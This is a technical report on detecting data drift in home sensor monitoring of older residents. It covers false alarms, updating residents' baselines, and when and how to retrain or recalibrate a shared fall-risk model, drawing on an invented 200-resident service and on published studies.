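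The system classified 88 per cent of changes correctly in one set of clinical recordings and 96 per cent in a set from intensive care. However, the researchers had created the changes themselves and labelled them in advance, counting added noise as harmless, for example, and a simulated sign of a heart attack as clinical. No clinician checked the labels, and the system's rule relies on some of the same assumptions as the labels about which changes matter. A simpler measure of the model's uncertainty reached 87 per cent on the first set, and the ECG alone reached 97 per cent on the intensive-care set.

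The two signals disagreed in 41 per cent of cases in the first set, and the breathing rule settled only about half of those correctly. The use of two different measurements could carry over to home wearables, although the study does not show that the method works on them. If a resident's watch records half as many steps as before while her motion detectors show the usual crossings and room visits, staff have a reason to check the watch before calling a nurse.

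### Ten false signals a day

A 5 per cent threshold produces many false signals when a service tests many residents often. If the invented service tests each of its 200 residents every day, it can expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false signals a day when nobody has changed, or about 3,650 a year. Suppose that four residents have slowed and that the test detects them with the recall of 0.66 from the simulated flats. On a typical day, staff would get two or three correct signals and about ten false ones.

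The false signals would also tend to recur for the same residents several days in a row, because each day's recent window shares six of its seven days with the previous day's. A resident whose first week was unusually quick may trigger them for months, because every later week looks slow by comparison.

Even a low rate of false alerts per person can produce many alerts across a group of residents. The control chart in the crossing-time study produced 0.18 false alerts per person per week. At that rate, there would be 36 false alerts a week for 200 residents.

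The number of readings also affects how often a detector gives false alarms. The population stability index sorts readings into ten bands and adds up the differences between each band's old and new share of readings. When Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed, the index signalled drift on all 30 days with 50 readings a day, on 29 days with 100, and on 1.6 days on average with 200. With a large reference set, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 divided by the number of readings. For 50 readings that is 0.18, just below the usual alarm level of 0.2. The index is therefore unsuitable for a single resident's week and only just usable for one reading from each of 200 residents.

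The usual remedy for repeated tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 200 residents, the threshold becomes 0.05/200 = 0.00025, and the chance of any false signal on a given day is at most 5 per cent. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's counts are identical with and without it.

With seven-day windows, the Mann-Whitney test could not signal a decline of any size after the correction. Fourteen values can be divided into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways. The most extreme result, with every recent crossing slower than every reference crossing or every one faster, therefore has a probability of 2/3,432, or about 0.0006, which is above the corrected threshold. Eight-day windows would allow a signal, but only if the crossing times in the two windows did not overlap. Two-week windows are more practical,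 though they take longer to fill with new readings.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of signals that are false, rather than the chance of any false signal. To keep that share to 10 per cent, the software sorts the 200 probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is no more than 0.10 × k/200, and signals for the residents with the k smallest probabilities. One resident with completely separated weeks would have a probability just above the limit of 0.0005 for k = 1, but two such residents would both be below the limit of 0.001 for k = 2, so the software would signal for both.

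Neither correction, applied separately each day, accounts for the service repeating its tests daily. Oda uses an e-process, which works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The stake starts at 1, and the odds are fair or worse if the claim is true, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. An analyst can check the stake every day without increasing this risk of a false alarm. To keep the same limit across all 200 residents, the service would wait for a stake of 4,000. In Oda's simulations, this approach took about 20 per cent longer to detect drift than repeated ordinary tests, which have no such guarantee.

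An easier option for a small service is to test weekly instead of daily, which reduces the expected false signals from 70 a week to 10 but can delay detection by up to six days.

### Finding the cause of a signal

When a detector signals drift, the service should check the sensors before drawing conclusions about the resident. The system can check whether battery levels, message counts or software versions changed, or a sensor was repaired, around the date the data changed.

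The next step is to compare homes. Without any drift, about 10 of the 200 residents trigger a signal each day, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 20 do so on the same day, neither chance nor independent illnesses are likely to explain it. Checking which homes and dates are affected can then help narrow down the cause.

| Pattern | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor in one home | Moved, failing or replaced sensor | Battery, message count, repair log |
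| Several sensors in one home | Illness, recovery, visitors, absence | Resident or carer |
| Many homes on the same day | Provider's software, sudden snow or heat | Release log, weather records |
| One type of device, over several weeks | Manufacturer's update reaching users at different times | Software version stored with each reading |
| Many homes, over several weeks | Change of season | Same period last year |

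A resident may be ill even when readings change across many homes for a shared reason. During a cold spell, most residents may walk less because they stay in, while one walks less because she has pneumonia. Staff should still check on anyone whose readings have changed much more than their neighbours'.

If these checks don't explain the change, someone needs to ask the resident or her carer whether, for example, she has been ill, started a medicine, begun to use a walking frame, had visitors or moved any furniture. In the Oldenburg study, participants had a switch by the front door to turn when other people came or went. A switch like this can save a telephone call, but only if people remember to use it.

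The call is easier if the system reports a specific change, such as later breakfasts or slower walks to the bathroom. *X-BCD* (2026), a system for people with mild cognitive impairment, describes changes in terms of daily routines, and the clinical team responded well to its explanations. *A Framework for Detecting and Analyzing Behavior Changes of Elderly People* (Zekri, Delot and colleagues, 2020) goes further and suggests a possible disease and its severity. Naming a disease is risky before anyone has ruled out a knocked sensor or a visiting relative, because it may discourage staff from looking for a simpler explanation.

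These steps must not delay help. Software can check the sensors and compare homes within minutes of a signal, but a carer should call at once if the readings suggest an emergency, such as no movement all morning.

### Harmless input shifts and invisible concept drift

Even a real and lasting change in the inputs may leave the predictions accurate, as it did when frailer residents joined the invented service. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports the same result in four real data sets, including one on hospital readmission of people with diabetes. All the drift detectors found clear shifts, but the model's accuracy fell by less than a set limit of about 4.8 percentage points. Most of the change involved cases the model already classified correctly. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a model that interprets tissue images on data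 from two new sites. Both sites' images differed greatly from the original ones, but the model became much less accurate at only one site.

Accuracy is a lenient standard, however. In the invented service, the handrails raised the error rate by only three points. That increase would count as harmless under the 4.8-point limit, even though the model then estimated slow walkers' risk at twice its true level.

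Some methods are designed to estimate the harm without waiting for outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Amoukou and colleagues, in which a second model is trained to predict the first model's errors. This could help when residents move into a range of readings where the shared model was always weak. But the second model is also trained on old outcomes, so if a new sedative makes the same readings more dangerous, the predicted errors will be out of date too.

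No test can detect the sedative's effect from sensor readings alone, because P(X) stays the same. Monitoring the model's risk scores does not help either, because the scores are calculated from X.

In Oda's simulations, a classifier that compared only the inputs found every input shift within about 1,000 cases but missed every change in P(Y|X) that left the inputs unchanged. Oda's method trains one classifier to separate old cases from new using X, and another using X and Y together. If adding the outcomes makes the cases easier to separate, the relationship between readings and outcomes has changed. The method correctly identified the type of drift in every simulated run that contained drift, but it needed between 500 and 1,650 labelled cases after the change. The invented service would take roughly 10 to 33 weeks to collect that many, plus the four-week wait for the last outcomes.

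Information from outside the sensors can reveal drift sooner. If a carer or pharmacist reports a new sedative on the day a resident starts it, staff know that her fall-risk score may be too low without waiting for falls to increase.

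## Updating each resident's baseline

Once a carer finds out why a resident's readings changed, the service has to decide what to compare her next readings with. It can keep the baseline from installation, update it every day, or update it only with days that look normal. A baseline that never changes can cause alerts for months after a change that everyone knows about. If the baseline changes too easily, it can absorb a slow decline, and the service may get no alert.

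### Fixed, rolling and selective baselines

A fixed baseline comes from a single period, usually the first weeks after installation. *Using Learning Techniques to Observe Elderly's Behavior Changes over Time* (Zekri, Delot and colleagues, 2020) treated the first month of one resident's data as her normal pattern and compared the rest of her 63 days with it. Isolated oddities, such as a 40-minute breakfast, were removed first, but an illness that lasted most of the month would remain and become part of her normal pattern.

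A rolling baseline averages data from the most recent days, such as the last 30. Carr (2015), in *Remote Monitoring in Geriatric Care*, writes that monitoring systems update their baselines this way because patients' health changes over time. Carr worked for a monitoring company, and the trade article gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

Even a short illness can distort a rolling baseline. Suppose a resident who normally walks at 0.90 m/s has flu and walks at 0.60 m/s for a week. Her baseline, a 30-day average, is then 0.83 m/s. If the flu leaves her walking at 0.80 m/s, she has lost 0.10 m/s but is only 0.03 m/s below her baseline. A system that alerts at a drop of 0.05 m/s would treat her as recovered.

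A selective baseline leaves out unusual days, such as those when a resident has flu. *A system for monitoring the functional status of older adults* (Friedrich, Elgert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that includes the Oldenburg method for monitoring daily routines. This method compares each day's activity map (the hourly shares of each sensor's messages) with a seven-day average. If the difference is within the limit, the day counts as normal and updates the baseline. Otherwise the baseline stays the same. Suppose a resident's kitchen sensor usually sends 20 per cent of its daily messages between eight and nine in the morning. If a day with 34 per cent counts as normal and replaces one of the seven, the average rises to 22 per cent.

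This part of the system raises an alarm only when about 30 per cent of the days between two monthly assessments (ten out of 31) are abnormal. If 16 per cent of ordinary days exceed the limit and the days are independent, a healthy resident reaches ten abnormal days in about one month out of 52. A service with 200 healthy residents would have about four false alarms a month, even though the software would flag about 32 residents a day.

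A selective baseline can also become too strict. Suppose the limits are two standard deviations on either side of the average, so that about 5 per cent of ordinary days fall outside them. If the software recalculates the standard deviation from accepted days only, the result is smaller, so the limits tighten and the software rejects more days. For normally distributed readings, this continues until it rejects about 15 per cent of ordinary days. With limits of one standard deviation, the narrowing never stops. Fixing the width of the limits at installation avoids the problem, provided the first weeks were typical.

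### How a rolling baseline absorbs a slow decline

Suppose a resident walks at 0.90 m/s and then slows by 0.02 m/s a month. The monitoring system alerts when her speed is at least 0.05 m/s below her baseline. If her baseline is fixed at 0.90 m/s, the first alert comes after 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 months.

A rolling baseline follows her down. The readings in a window of the preceding w days are (w + 1)/2 days old on average. If she slows by r each day, the baseline is therefore above her current speed by

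gap = r × (w + 1)/2

With a 30-day window and r = 0.02/30, the gap is about 0.01 m/s. It stays that size for as long as the decline continues at this rate, so the system never alerts. In a year she loses 0.24 m/s, more than twice the 0.10 m/s that clinicians widely treat as important, and the time she takes to walk four metres rises from 4.4 to 6.1 seconds.

A selective baseline also accepts these days, because each is within 0.05 m/s of the average. If every accepted day replaces the oldest one, it behaves like the rolling baseline and never triggers an alert. If the software keeps all accepted days, the average falls half as fast as her speed, and the first alert comes after about five months. From then on, the software rejects every day and the baseline stops changing.

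| Months of decline (invented) | Walking speed, m/s | Below fixed baseline | Below 30-day rolling baseline | Below selective baseline that keeps all accepted days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.05, alert | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.10, alert | 0.01 | 0.05, alert |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.24, alert | 0.01 | 0.19, alert |

A steadily declining resident would have to slow by almost 0.10 m/s every month to trigger an alert against the 30-day baseline. Some declines are too slow for even a fixed baseline to catch. The ORCATECH fallers slowed by only 0.1 cm/s a week relative to the controls, so a drop of 0.05 m/s would take 50 weeks.

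Other measures have the same weakness. *Acceptability Among Community Healthcare Nurses of Intelligent Wireless Sensor-system Technology* describes a three-month trial in which software checked for deviations of more than 20 per cent from a resident's behaviour over the previous two weeks. If that two-week baseline moves forward daily, a resident whose activity drops by 5 per cent of its original level each month is never more than a few per cent below the baseline. Her decline would pass 20 per cent of a fixed two-week baseline after four months, by which time the trial had ended.

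Residents can wrongly take a lack of alerts as a sign that they are well. In *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place*, Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) monitored 48 homes, mostly for six months, and warned participants against this assumption. One participant with recent symptoms still made it.

### Repeated alerts after a stroke or a move

A fixed baseline fails when a change is large and permanent. If a stroke slows a resident's walking speed from 0.90 to 0.60 m/s, the system alerts every day from then on. If she later slows to 0.50 m/s, staff receive the same daily alert and may not notice the further decline. A 30-day rolling baseline would alert for 26 days and then stop, whether or not anyone had responded.

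After a resident moves house, her old baseline may be meaningless because her usual routes have different lengths. Her alerts will continue until somebody replaces the baseline.

Friedrich and colleagues warn that clinicians will lose confidence in a system that raises too many false alarms. *Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place* cites a three-month British pilot in which 46 of 61 alerts were false, and participants felt that continuing false alerts undermined their trust in the system. Neither source measures how staff respond to an alert that has repeated for 40 days.

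In the larger study by Fritz and colleagues, a system that compared each resident with her own usual routine generated 4,719 alerts, nearly four per home per week. Of these, 93 per cent needed no action. Residents answered 1.6 per cent of the emails and 7.8 per cent of the text messages that followed. Many preferred a telephone call, so their low response rate was not necessarily due to alert fatigue. Community health workers, with help from nurses, responded to 78 per cent of the alerts, but that rate may be hard to reproduce outside a study that pays people to answer them.

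That system suppressed repeats of the same alert for a week. For the resident who had a stroke, this would reduce 365 alerts a year to about 52. But it would not correct the baseline, and the system would not report a further decline within the week.

### Keeping a long-term and a short-term baseline

A service can keep two baselines, a 30-day average for detecting sudden changes and an older one for detecting slow declines. The older one could be the average of days 91 to 120 before today, whose readings are 105.5 days old on average. The resident losing 0.02 m/s a month would now be 0.07 m/s below this older baseline, enough for an alert. After a stroke, alerts against this baseline would stop within four months if the resident's speed remained steady.

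The older window still misses anyone whose walking speed falls by less than about 0.014 m/s a month, which can add up to 0.17 m/s in a year. The year-on-year comparison used for seasonal drift would reveal this loss, but only after a year of monitoring. Staff can respond to a sudden drop with a prompt call and to a slow decline with a planned assessment.

A case described by Friedrich and colleagues shows why the starting point matters. An 84-year-old man on an exercise programme initially took 31.63 seconds to complete the Timed Up and Go, a test of standing up, walking and sitting down again. The system's first alarm came in month 8, when his time improved from 24.72 to 21.87 seconds. Before that, he had improved by almost 7 seconds without an alarm, over three times the smallest change the test can reliably detect. The system scored the test in broad bands, and he stayed in the same one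 throughout. Such bands can hide gradual change much as rolling baselines can, and a slow deterioration could have gone unnoticed too.

None of these home studies compares using two baselines with using one, so the argument for using both is based only on calculation. Two baselines also require two sets of tests, which produce more false signals unless the service tightens the thresholds.

### Limiting how far a baseline can move

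Another safeguard lets the rolling baseline move by a set amount, say 0.05 m/s, before a person has to approve any further change. In the example of slow decline, the baseline reaches this limit after about three months, when the resident has slowed by 0.06 m/s. If the reviewer approves each new level and the decline continues, the next reviews are at about 5.5, 8 and 10.5 months.

A reviewer who sees only the last approved value will see four separate changes of 0.05 m/s, none large enough to seem important. The review screen should therefore also show the original baseline, and a total loss of 0.10 m/s should lead to an assessment even if someone approved every step.

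No field evidence supports a numerical limit of this kind. The closest example is a project in rural Spain, which Fernández-Solana, Vélez-Santamaría and colleagues (2026) describe in *IoT-Based Intervention and Home Support to Address Frailty-Related Vulnerability and Well-Being*. The project set alert thresholds from each person's usual routine, and carers then adjusted them to reduce unnecessary alerts and allow for changes in health or habits. The system generated 150 alerts for 144 people in three months, and carers acted on about 80 per cent of the alerts.

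That is about one alert per person in three months, whereas the American homes had nearly four a week. The shares of alerts that led to action are not comparable, because only the Spanish study counted a telephone call as action. Spanish carers also generally visited every day for 60 to 90 minutes, so they could notice a decline without an alert. Fernández-Solana and colleagues did not compare adjusted thresholds with unadjusted ones or count the declines that the system missed. A carer who loosens a threshold because a resident "always walks slowly now" can hide that resident's decline as effectively as a rolling baseline does.

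### Resetting after a carer confirms the cause

Baldewijns and colleagues reset their control chart automatically after three consecutive alarm days so that it could detect a second change. The new baseline comes from the 14 days before the last alarm day. The reset stops endless alerts, but after a sudden change those 14 days include readings from before and after it. Suppose a resident's crossing time jumps from 5 to 8 seconds and the alarms come on the second, third and fourth slow days. The 14 days then contain 11 fast days and three slow ones, so the new baseline is 5.6 seconds, well below her current time. Mixing old and new readings also inflates the standard deviation, which widens the control limits.

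A slow decline can still trigger alerts when the baseline resets automatically. With the 0.05 m/s threshold, the resident who loses 0.24 m/s in a year would trigger about five rounds of alerts. But each reset makes the previous loss part of her baseline, even if nobody has called her.

A confirmed reset keeps the existing baseline until a carer has recorded why the readings changed. Friedrich and colleagues show why this is needed with the example of a resident who has stopped using her kettle. The kettle may be broken, or she may no longer be able to press the switch, and only a conversation can establish which. The cause determines what to do with the baseline.

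| What the carer finds | What to do with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Short illness | Keep it and leave out the days of illness |
| Stroke or other lasting change | Set a temporary one, then a new one when recovery levels off |
| Moved or replaced sensor | Replace it only for the features that use that sensor |
| House move | Start a new one and keep the old record |
| No explanation | Keep it and arrange an assessment |

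Resetting the baseline too early after a stroke can hide a later decline. If the baseline is set to 0.60 m/s in the second week and the resident later recovers to 0.80 m/s, she can lose almost all of that recovery without falling below her baseline. A temporary baseline should expire on a set date, when someone checks whether her walking has settled. A house move causes a different problem, because her health may have changed at the same time and perhaps caused the move. Timing her walk over the same distance before and after the move would allow a comparison that doesn't depend on either home's sensors.

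No field study has tested whether confirmed resets catch more declines than automatic ones. In the American study, health workers and nurses made 1,060 contacts with residents about alerts, while emails and texts mostly went unanswered, which suggests having staff contact residents to confirm a change. But a resident's own explanation may not be enough. Fritz and colleagues identified the normalising of symptoms as a concept in their interviews and notes, and a resident who attributes her slower walk to age may persuade a carer to reset the baseline when she needs a doctor.

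If the shared model uses the difference from the resident's baseline as a feature, a reset also immediately changes that feature from −0.30 m/s to zero, and her risk score may drop although she is no safer. If developers store the original baseline, they can include the total change since installation as a separate feature when they next retrain the model.

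## Deciding when and how to retrain the shared model

Resetting a baseline affects one resident, but updating the shared model can change the scores of all 200. The service has to decide when the evidence justifies an update and how much of the model to change. Sometimes it should leave the model alone and correct a sensor instead.

### Four retraining triggers

A retraining trigger is the condition that starts an update. It can be a calendar date, a drift detector's signal, a measured fall in accuracy or a known event, such as new firmware (the software built into a device).

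| Trigger | What it needs | What it misses | Cost of a false trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Enough new labels by each date | Changes between dates, until the next one | An unnecessary update, which may make the model worse |
| Drift detector's signal | Sensor readings and a reference period | Changes in risk that leave the readings the same | Staff time, or a needless update if retraining is automatic |
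| Measured fall in accuracy | Complete fall records | Recent changes and small ones | Scores adjusted to fit a run of chance falls |
| Known event | Notice from manufacturers, technicians and carers | Changes that nobody reports | A few hours of checks |

Published update schedules for clinical models vary widely. According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, the developers of QRISK, a British cardiovascular risk calculator, update it every year. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) notes that the American College of Surgeons retrains its model for comparing surgical quality twice a year. The US formula for allocating donor lungs, in use since 2005, was updated only twice in its first ten years. All three draw on far more data than a small home service can collect. The invented service records about 260 falls a year, so a model updated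 every three months would have only about 65 new falls to learn from each time.

If retraining is triggered by a drop in measured accuracy, chance alone can set it off. Even when a model correctly predicts an average of 20 falls every four weeks, at least 28 will occur in about one four-week period in 20. If staff then scaled the model up to predict 28, slow walkers' predicted risk of falling would rise from 30 to 40 per cent, although their actual risk had not changed.

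Known events give the earliest warning of drift. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that a team track upcoming software changes and new clinical guidance and work out which models each will affect. This takes expert time, and no team can foresee every change. Hospitals have traditionally relied on user complaints instead, but by the time a nurse complains, she may already have been misled by the model and stopped trusting it.

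*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between the drawbacks of retraining and the consequences of the old model's mistakes. For 200 residents, the computing costs almost nothing. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk that the new model is worse.

### Fixed schedules against detectors

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining triggers in 3,933 simulated runs. In the main experiment, the relationship between inputs and outcome changed halfway through a stream of 10,000 cases. Each policy could retrain the model only 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took effect after a delay. The table gives accuracy after the change for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

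| Trigger | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error rate above a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN's signal | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule performed best on sudden and gradual change, mainly because the other triggers made poor use of their retrainings. When new models took effect quickly, the error threshold triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings in response to random noise before the change, leaving none for afterwards. ADWIN often failed to signal gradual change at all. The error threshold performed best on recurring change, but its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

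The strict limit on retrainings makes the error threshold look weaker than it is, because a real service that had used up its allowance could usually retrain once more. With longer delays, accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49 to 72 per cent with the same trigger, because no new retraining could start while another was in progress. A service might get the same benefit by setting a minimum interval between retrainings.

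Delays can also disrupt a fixed schedule. In the simulation, retraining was planned every 500 cases, and a delay of 520 cases made the service skip every other one. If a home service needs four weeks to get labels and six to prepare and check a new model, it can't update monthly.

Dasari assumed that the correct label arrives immediately after each prediction. A model that learned from every new case then did about equally well under every retraining policy, including never retraining. A fall model cannot learn this way because its labels take four weeks to arrive. Rare outcomes are also a problem. In a set of card transactions of which 3.5 per cent were fraudulent, ADWIN used its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

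*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) compared scheduled and detector-led retraining on records of failing disks and computing jobs. It used three versions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to detect drift in the inputs. One version never signalled on one set of job records, and the model's c-statistic stayed at least four points below that of any other retrained model. On another set, two versions signalled so often that they used more energy than daily retraining. On each data set, at least one detector saved energy without losing accuracy, but the best detector varied.

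Neither study used data from residents' care, but their results are a reason not to let a detector automatically trigger retraining of a fall model. A small service can schedule regular reviews, check known events at once, and look for the cause when a detector signals drift.

### From correcting a sensor to redesigning the model

The cause determines how much to change.

| Response | What changes | When it fits |
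|---|---|---|
| Repair the sensor or correct its readings | The inputs | A detector has moved, or new firmware reads differently |
| Change the alert threshold | Who gets a visit | The risks are right, but staff have too many or too few alerts |
| Recalibrate the intercept | One number | Risks are too low or too high for everyone |
| Recalibrate the intercept and slope | Two numbers | Scores are too extreme or too close together |
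| Refit the model | The weight of every feature | Individual features now imply different risks |
| Redesign the model | The features or the type of model | The model lacks information that it needs |

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats the advice to measure a model's accuracy on new data before updating it. Otherwise, developers cannot tell whether the update helped.

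Changing the alert threshold can be a useful stopgap. After the floor polish raised every risk by a quarter, a score of 16 per cent meant a true risk of 20 per cent. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 16 per cent would immediately direct the physiotherapist to the right people, although the percentages on the screen would still be too low. But when ten residents received walking frames, the model ranked them too high, and changing the threshold could not correct the ranking. If the model has no feature for frames, developers have to redesign it to include one.

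### How recalibration changes a score

Recalibration works on the logarithm of the odds, or logit:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

Here a is the intercept and b is the slope. Analysts estimate them by fitting a logistic regression to the new outcomes, with the old model's logit as the only input. If the old model is perfectly calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. To recalibrate only the intercept, they fix b at 1. A positive a then raises every score, and a negative a lowers them all. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out that recalibration leaves discrimination unchanged, because residents stay in the same order.

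The next table shows both kinds of recalibration applied, with unlimited data, to the sedative example. In that example, only slow walkers' risk rose, to 55 per cent.

| Model | a | b | Slow walkers | Others | Expected fallers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0 | 1 | 30% | 5% | 20 |
| Intercept only | 0.53 | 1 | 42% | 8% | 30 |
| Intercept and slope | 1.47 | 1.50 | 55% | 5% | 30 |

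Correcting only the intercept gives the right total, but the model still underestimates slow walkers' risk and now overestimates everyone else's. Correcting both numbers gives the exact risks here because the invented model has only two scores. In a model with a full range of scores, some slow walkers would not be taking the sedative, and recalibration could not tell them apart from those who were.

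*Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke models, recommends correcting only the intercept when the outcome has become more or less common, and correcting both the intercept and the slope when the original model may have overfitted its training data. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that correcting both generally worked better for a model in a New York hospital group.

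### Why few falls favour a small change

Every number that an update estimates is subject to chance. For the intercept alone, the standard error is approximately

SE(a) = 1 / √( Σ p(1 − p) ), summed over all scores

In one four-week period, the sum is 40 × 0.30 × 0.70 + 160 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 16, so the standard error is 0.25. The floor polish requires a correction of about 0.29, barely more than the standard error. After four periods, the standard error is 0.125 and the correction is clearly distinguishable from chance. Refitting estimates many more numbers from the same falls, so each estimate is less certain.

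*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) tested ways of updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The researchers updated the model after each of 24 quarters and tested it on the next quarter's patients. Quarters averaged 456 patients and 60 deaths. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

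| Quarterly update | Data used | Brier score | c-statistic | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | Latest quarter | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | Latest quarter | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Refit | Latest quarter | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refit | Latest eight quarters | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Refitting on one quarter's data re-estimated 15 parameters from about 60 deaths, and the refitted model ranked patients less accurately than the original. Its calibration slope was 0.02, so the differences it predicted between patients were almost worthless. With eight quarters of data, refitting did about as well as recalibration. A home service with 20 falls every four weeks would take 12 weeks to record 60 falls.

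The study's quarterly updates used one-year outcomes from the previous quarter's patients, which a hospital would not have known for another year. The benefit of quarterly updates is therefore probably overstated, but the comparison between methods is still useful because the problem affects all of them.

A refit can also reverse the direction of a feature's effect in the model. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* updated a lung-surgery model for Chinese patients. In the original model, opening the chest raised the odds of complications by 64 per cent. After the fullest update, it lowered them by 60 per cent. The c-statistic rose only from 0.694 to 0.703. The reversal may reflect a real difference between the two groups of patients, but such a small gain is weak support for so large a change.

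Larger samples can justify refitting. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* used a series of statistical tests to select no update, one of the two kinds of recalibration or a refit. For a pregnancy model with a large sample, the tests led to a refit at both the original hospital and a new one. In the lung-transplant data, the same procedure kept the old model in 12 of 24 quarters and refitted it in five, but performed worse than recalibration. Because there were few deaths, the tests could miss a real change, and the refits were unstable.

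No updating method is always best. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* tested updates to a model that predicts death from COVID-19. Refitting raised the c-statistic from 0.92 to 0.93 in one period, but in the next period the refitted model scored 0.91 and the original scored 0.94. A home service should therefore start with the smallest update that addresses the cause and compare the updated model with the old one on later residents' outcomes.

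### How far back the training data should go

Developers can train an updated model on the full history or on a sliding window, which adds new data and drops the oldest. After a sudden change, most of the full history is out of date. Suppose the invented service has three years of data (39 four-week periods) from before the sedative and three periods from after it. A refit on all the data estimates slow walkers' risk at 32 per cent, when the true figure is 55 per cent. A refit on only the last three periods gives 55 per cent on average, with a standard error of 4.5 percentage points.

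For gradual drift, the best length depends on how fast the risk is changing. A longer window reduces chance error but contains older data.

| Window | Slow walkers' scores | Standard error at 30% risk | Underestimate if risk rises 1 point per period | Underestimate if risk rises 0.1 points per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 120 | 4.2 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 13 periods | 520 | 2.0 points | 7 points | 0.7 points |

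The short window is better for the fast rise and the long window for the slow one, which broadly supports Schnellinger and colleagues' suggestion that short windows suit sudden changes and long ones gradual changes. In the disk and job records, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that the two approaches differed by no more than about 1.5 points in the c-statistic. Their longest data set covered only one year, so they could not test how either approach handles repeated seasons.

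A short training window is risky when drift is seasonal. The Hokkaido participants averaged 2,575 steps a day in the colder months, 31 per cent fewer than in the warmer ones. If developers refit the model on winter data alone, it may associate 2,575 steps a day with average risk. In July, it would then give most residents low risk scores because they walk more in summer, and it would give an average score to a resident who still took only 2,575 steps.

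A training window of at least a year includes every season. Developers can also add the month as a feature, as Davis and colleagues did in their model of pneumonia after surgery, but a model cannot learn what is normal in July without July data. After a sudden change, developers can keep the older model's seasonal pattern and recalibrate only its intercept on recent outcomes.

### Forgetting rare groups

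A model can lose what it learned about a group that is missing from recent data. Catastrophic forgetting is a severe form of this, in which a model loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. Pavan and colleagues distinguish methods that discard outdated knowledge from methods that add new knowledge while keeping the old. A home service needs both, because it should discard the readings of a faulty sensor but keep what it knows about winter and rare illnesses.

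Rare groups can disappear from a short window by chance. In seven of the 24 quarters in the lung-transplant study, no patient had the sharp rise in creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) that the model used as a feature, so a refit could not estimate its effect. If five of the invented service's residents have Parkinson's disease and each has a 10 per cent chance of a fall in four weeks, they receive 15 scores over three four-week periods. The chance that none of those scores is followed by a fall is 0.9¹⁵, or 21 per cent, and a model refitted on those 12 weeks might then treat the disease as protective. Over a year, the chance of seeing no falls in this group drops to 0.1 per cent.

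Developers can keep older records from rare groups in the training data if the sensors and care have not changed too much. They can also use shrinkage, which limits how far the new data can move each feature's weight.

An update may not help everyone, even when the data set is large. In their study of 1.7 million operations on US veterans, Davis and colleagues recalibrated models when ADWIN detected that calibration had worsened across all patients. Some updates narrowed differences in accuracy between Black and white patients or between women and men, while others widened them. A home service should therefore check each update separately for residents who use walking frames and for those who have dementia, even though these groups are small.

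### Testing whether enough new data exist

After a sudden change, retraining too early fits the model to noise, while waiting too long leaves the old model in use. In *When to Retrain After Drift*, Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026) propose CALIPER, a test that estimates how much new data to collect before retraining. CALIPER starts when a drift detector signals a change, and it needs no labels.

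Each time a set of readings arrives, the software predicts it from the previous set, using only data since the change. It makes the prediction seven times and gives similar past situations more weight each time. A past situation at distance r from the current one, relative to the average distance, has the weight

w = exp(−θr)

where θ rises from 0 to 16. At θ = 0, all past situations count equally. Retraining starts when two conditions hold. The total prediction error must never increase as θ rises, which suggests that similar situations now lead to similar results. The effective number of past situations at θ = 16, (Σw)²/Σw², must also be at least 3(d + 1), where d is the number of features.

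The researchers tested CALIPER on data from motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic mathematical systems, and compared it with always waiting for 128, 512 or 2,048 readings. With a small neural network on the motion data, CALIPER's mean squared error was 7.1, against 9.9, 23.9 and 11.0 for the fixed amounts. They conclude that CALIPER consistently matches or beats the best fixed amount, but on the chemical-plant data with ADWIN, for example, waiting for 128 readings gave an error about a tenth lower than CALIPER's for two of the four types of model.

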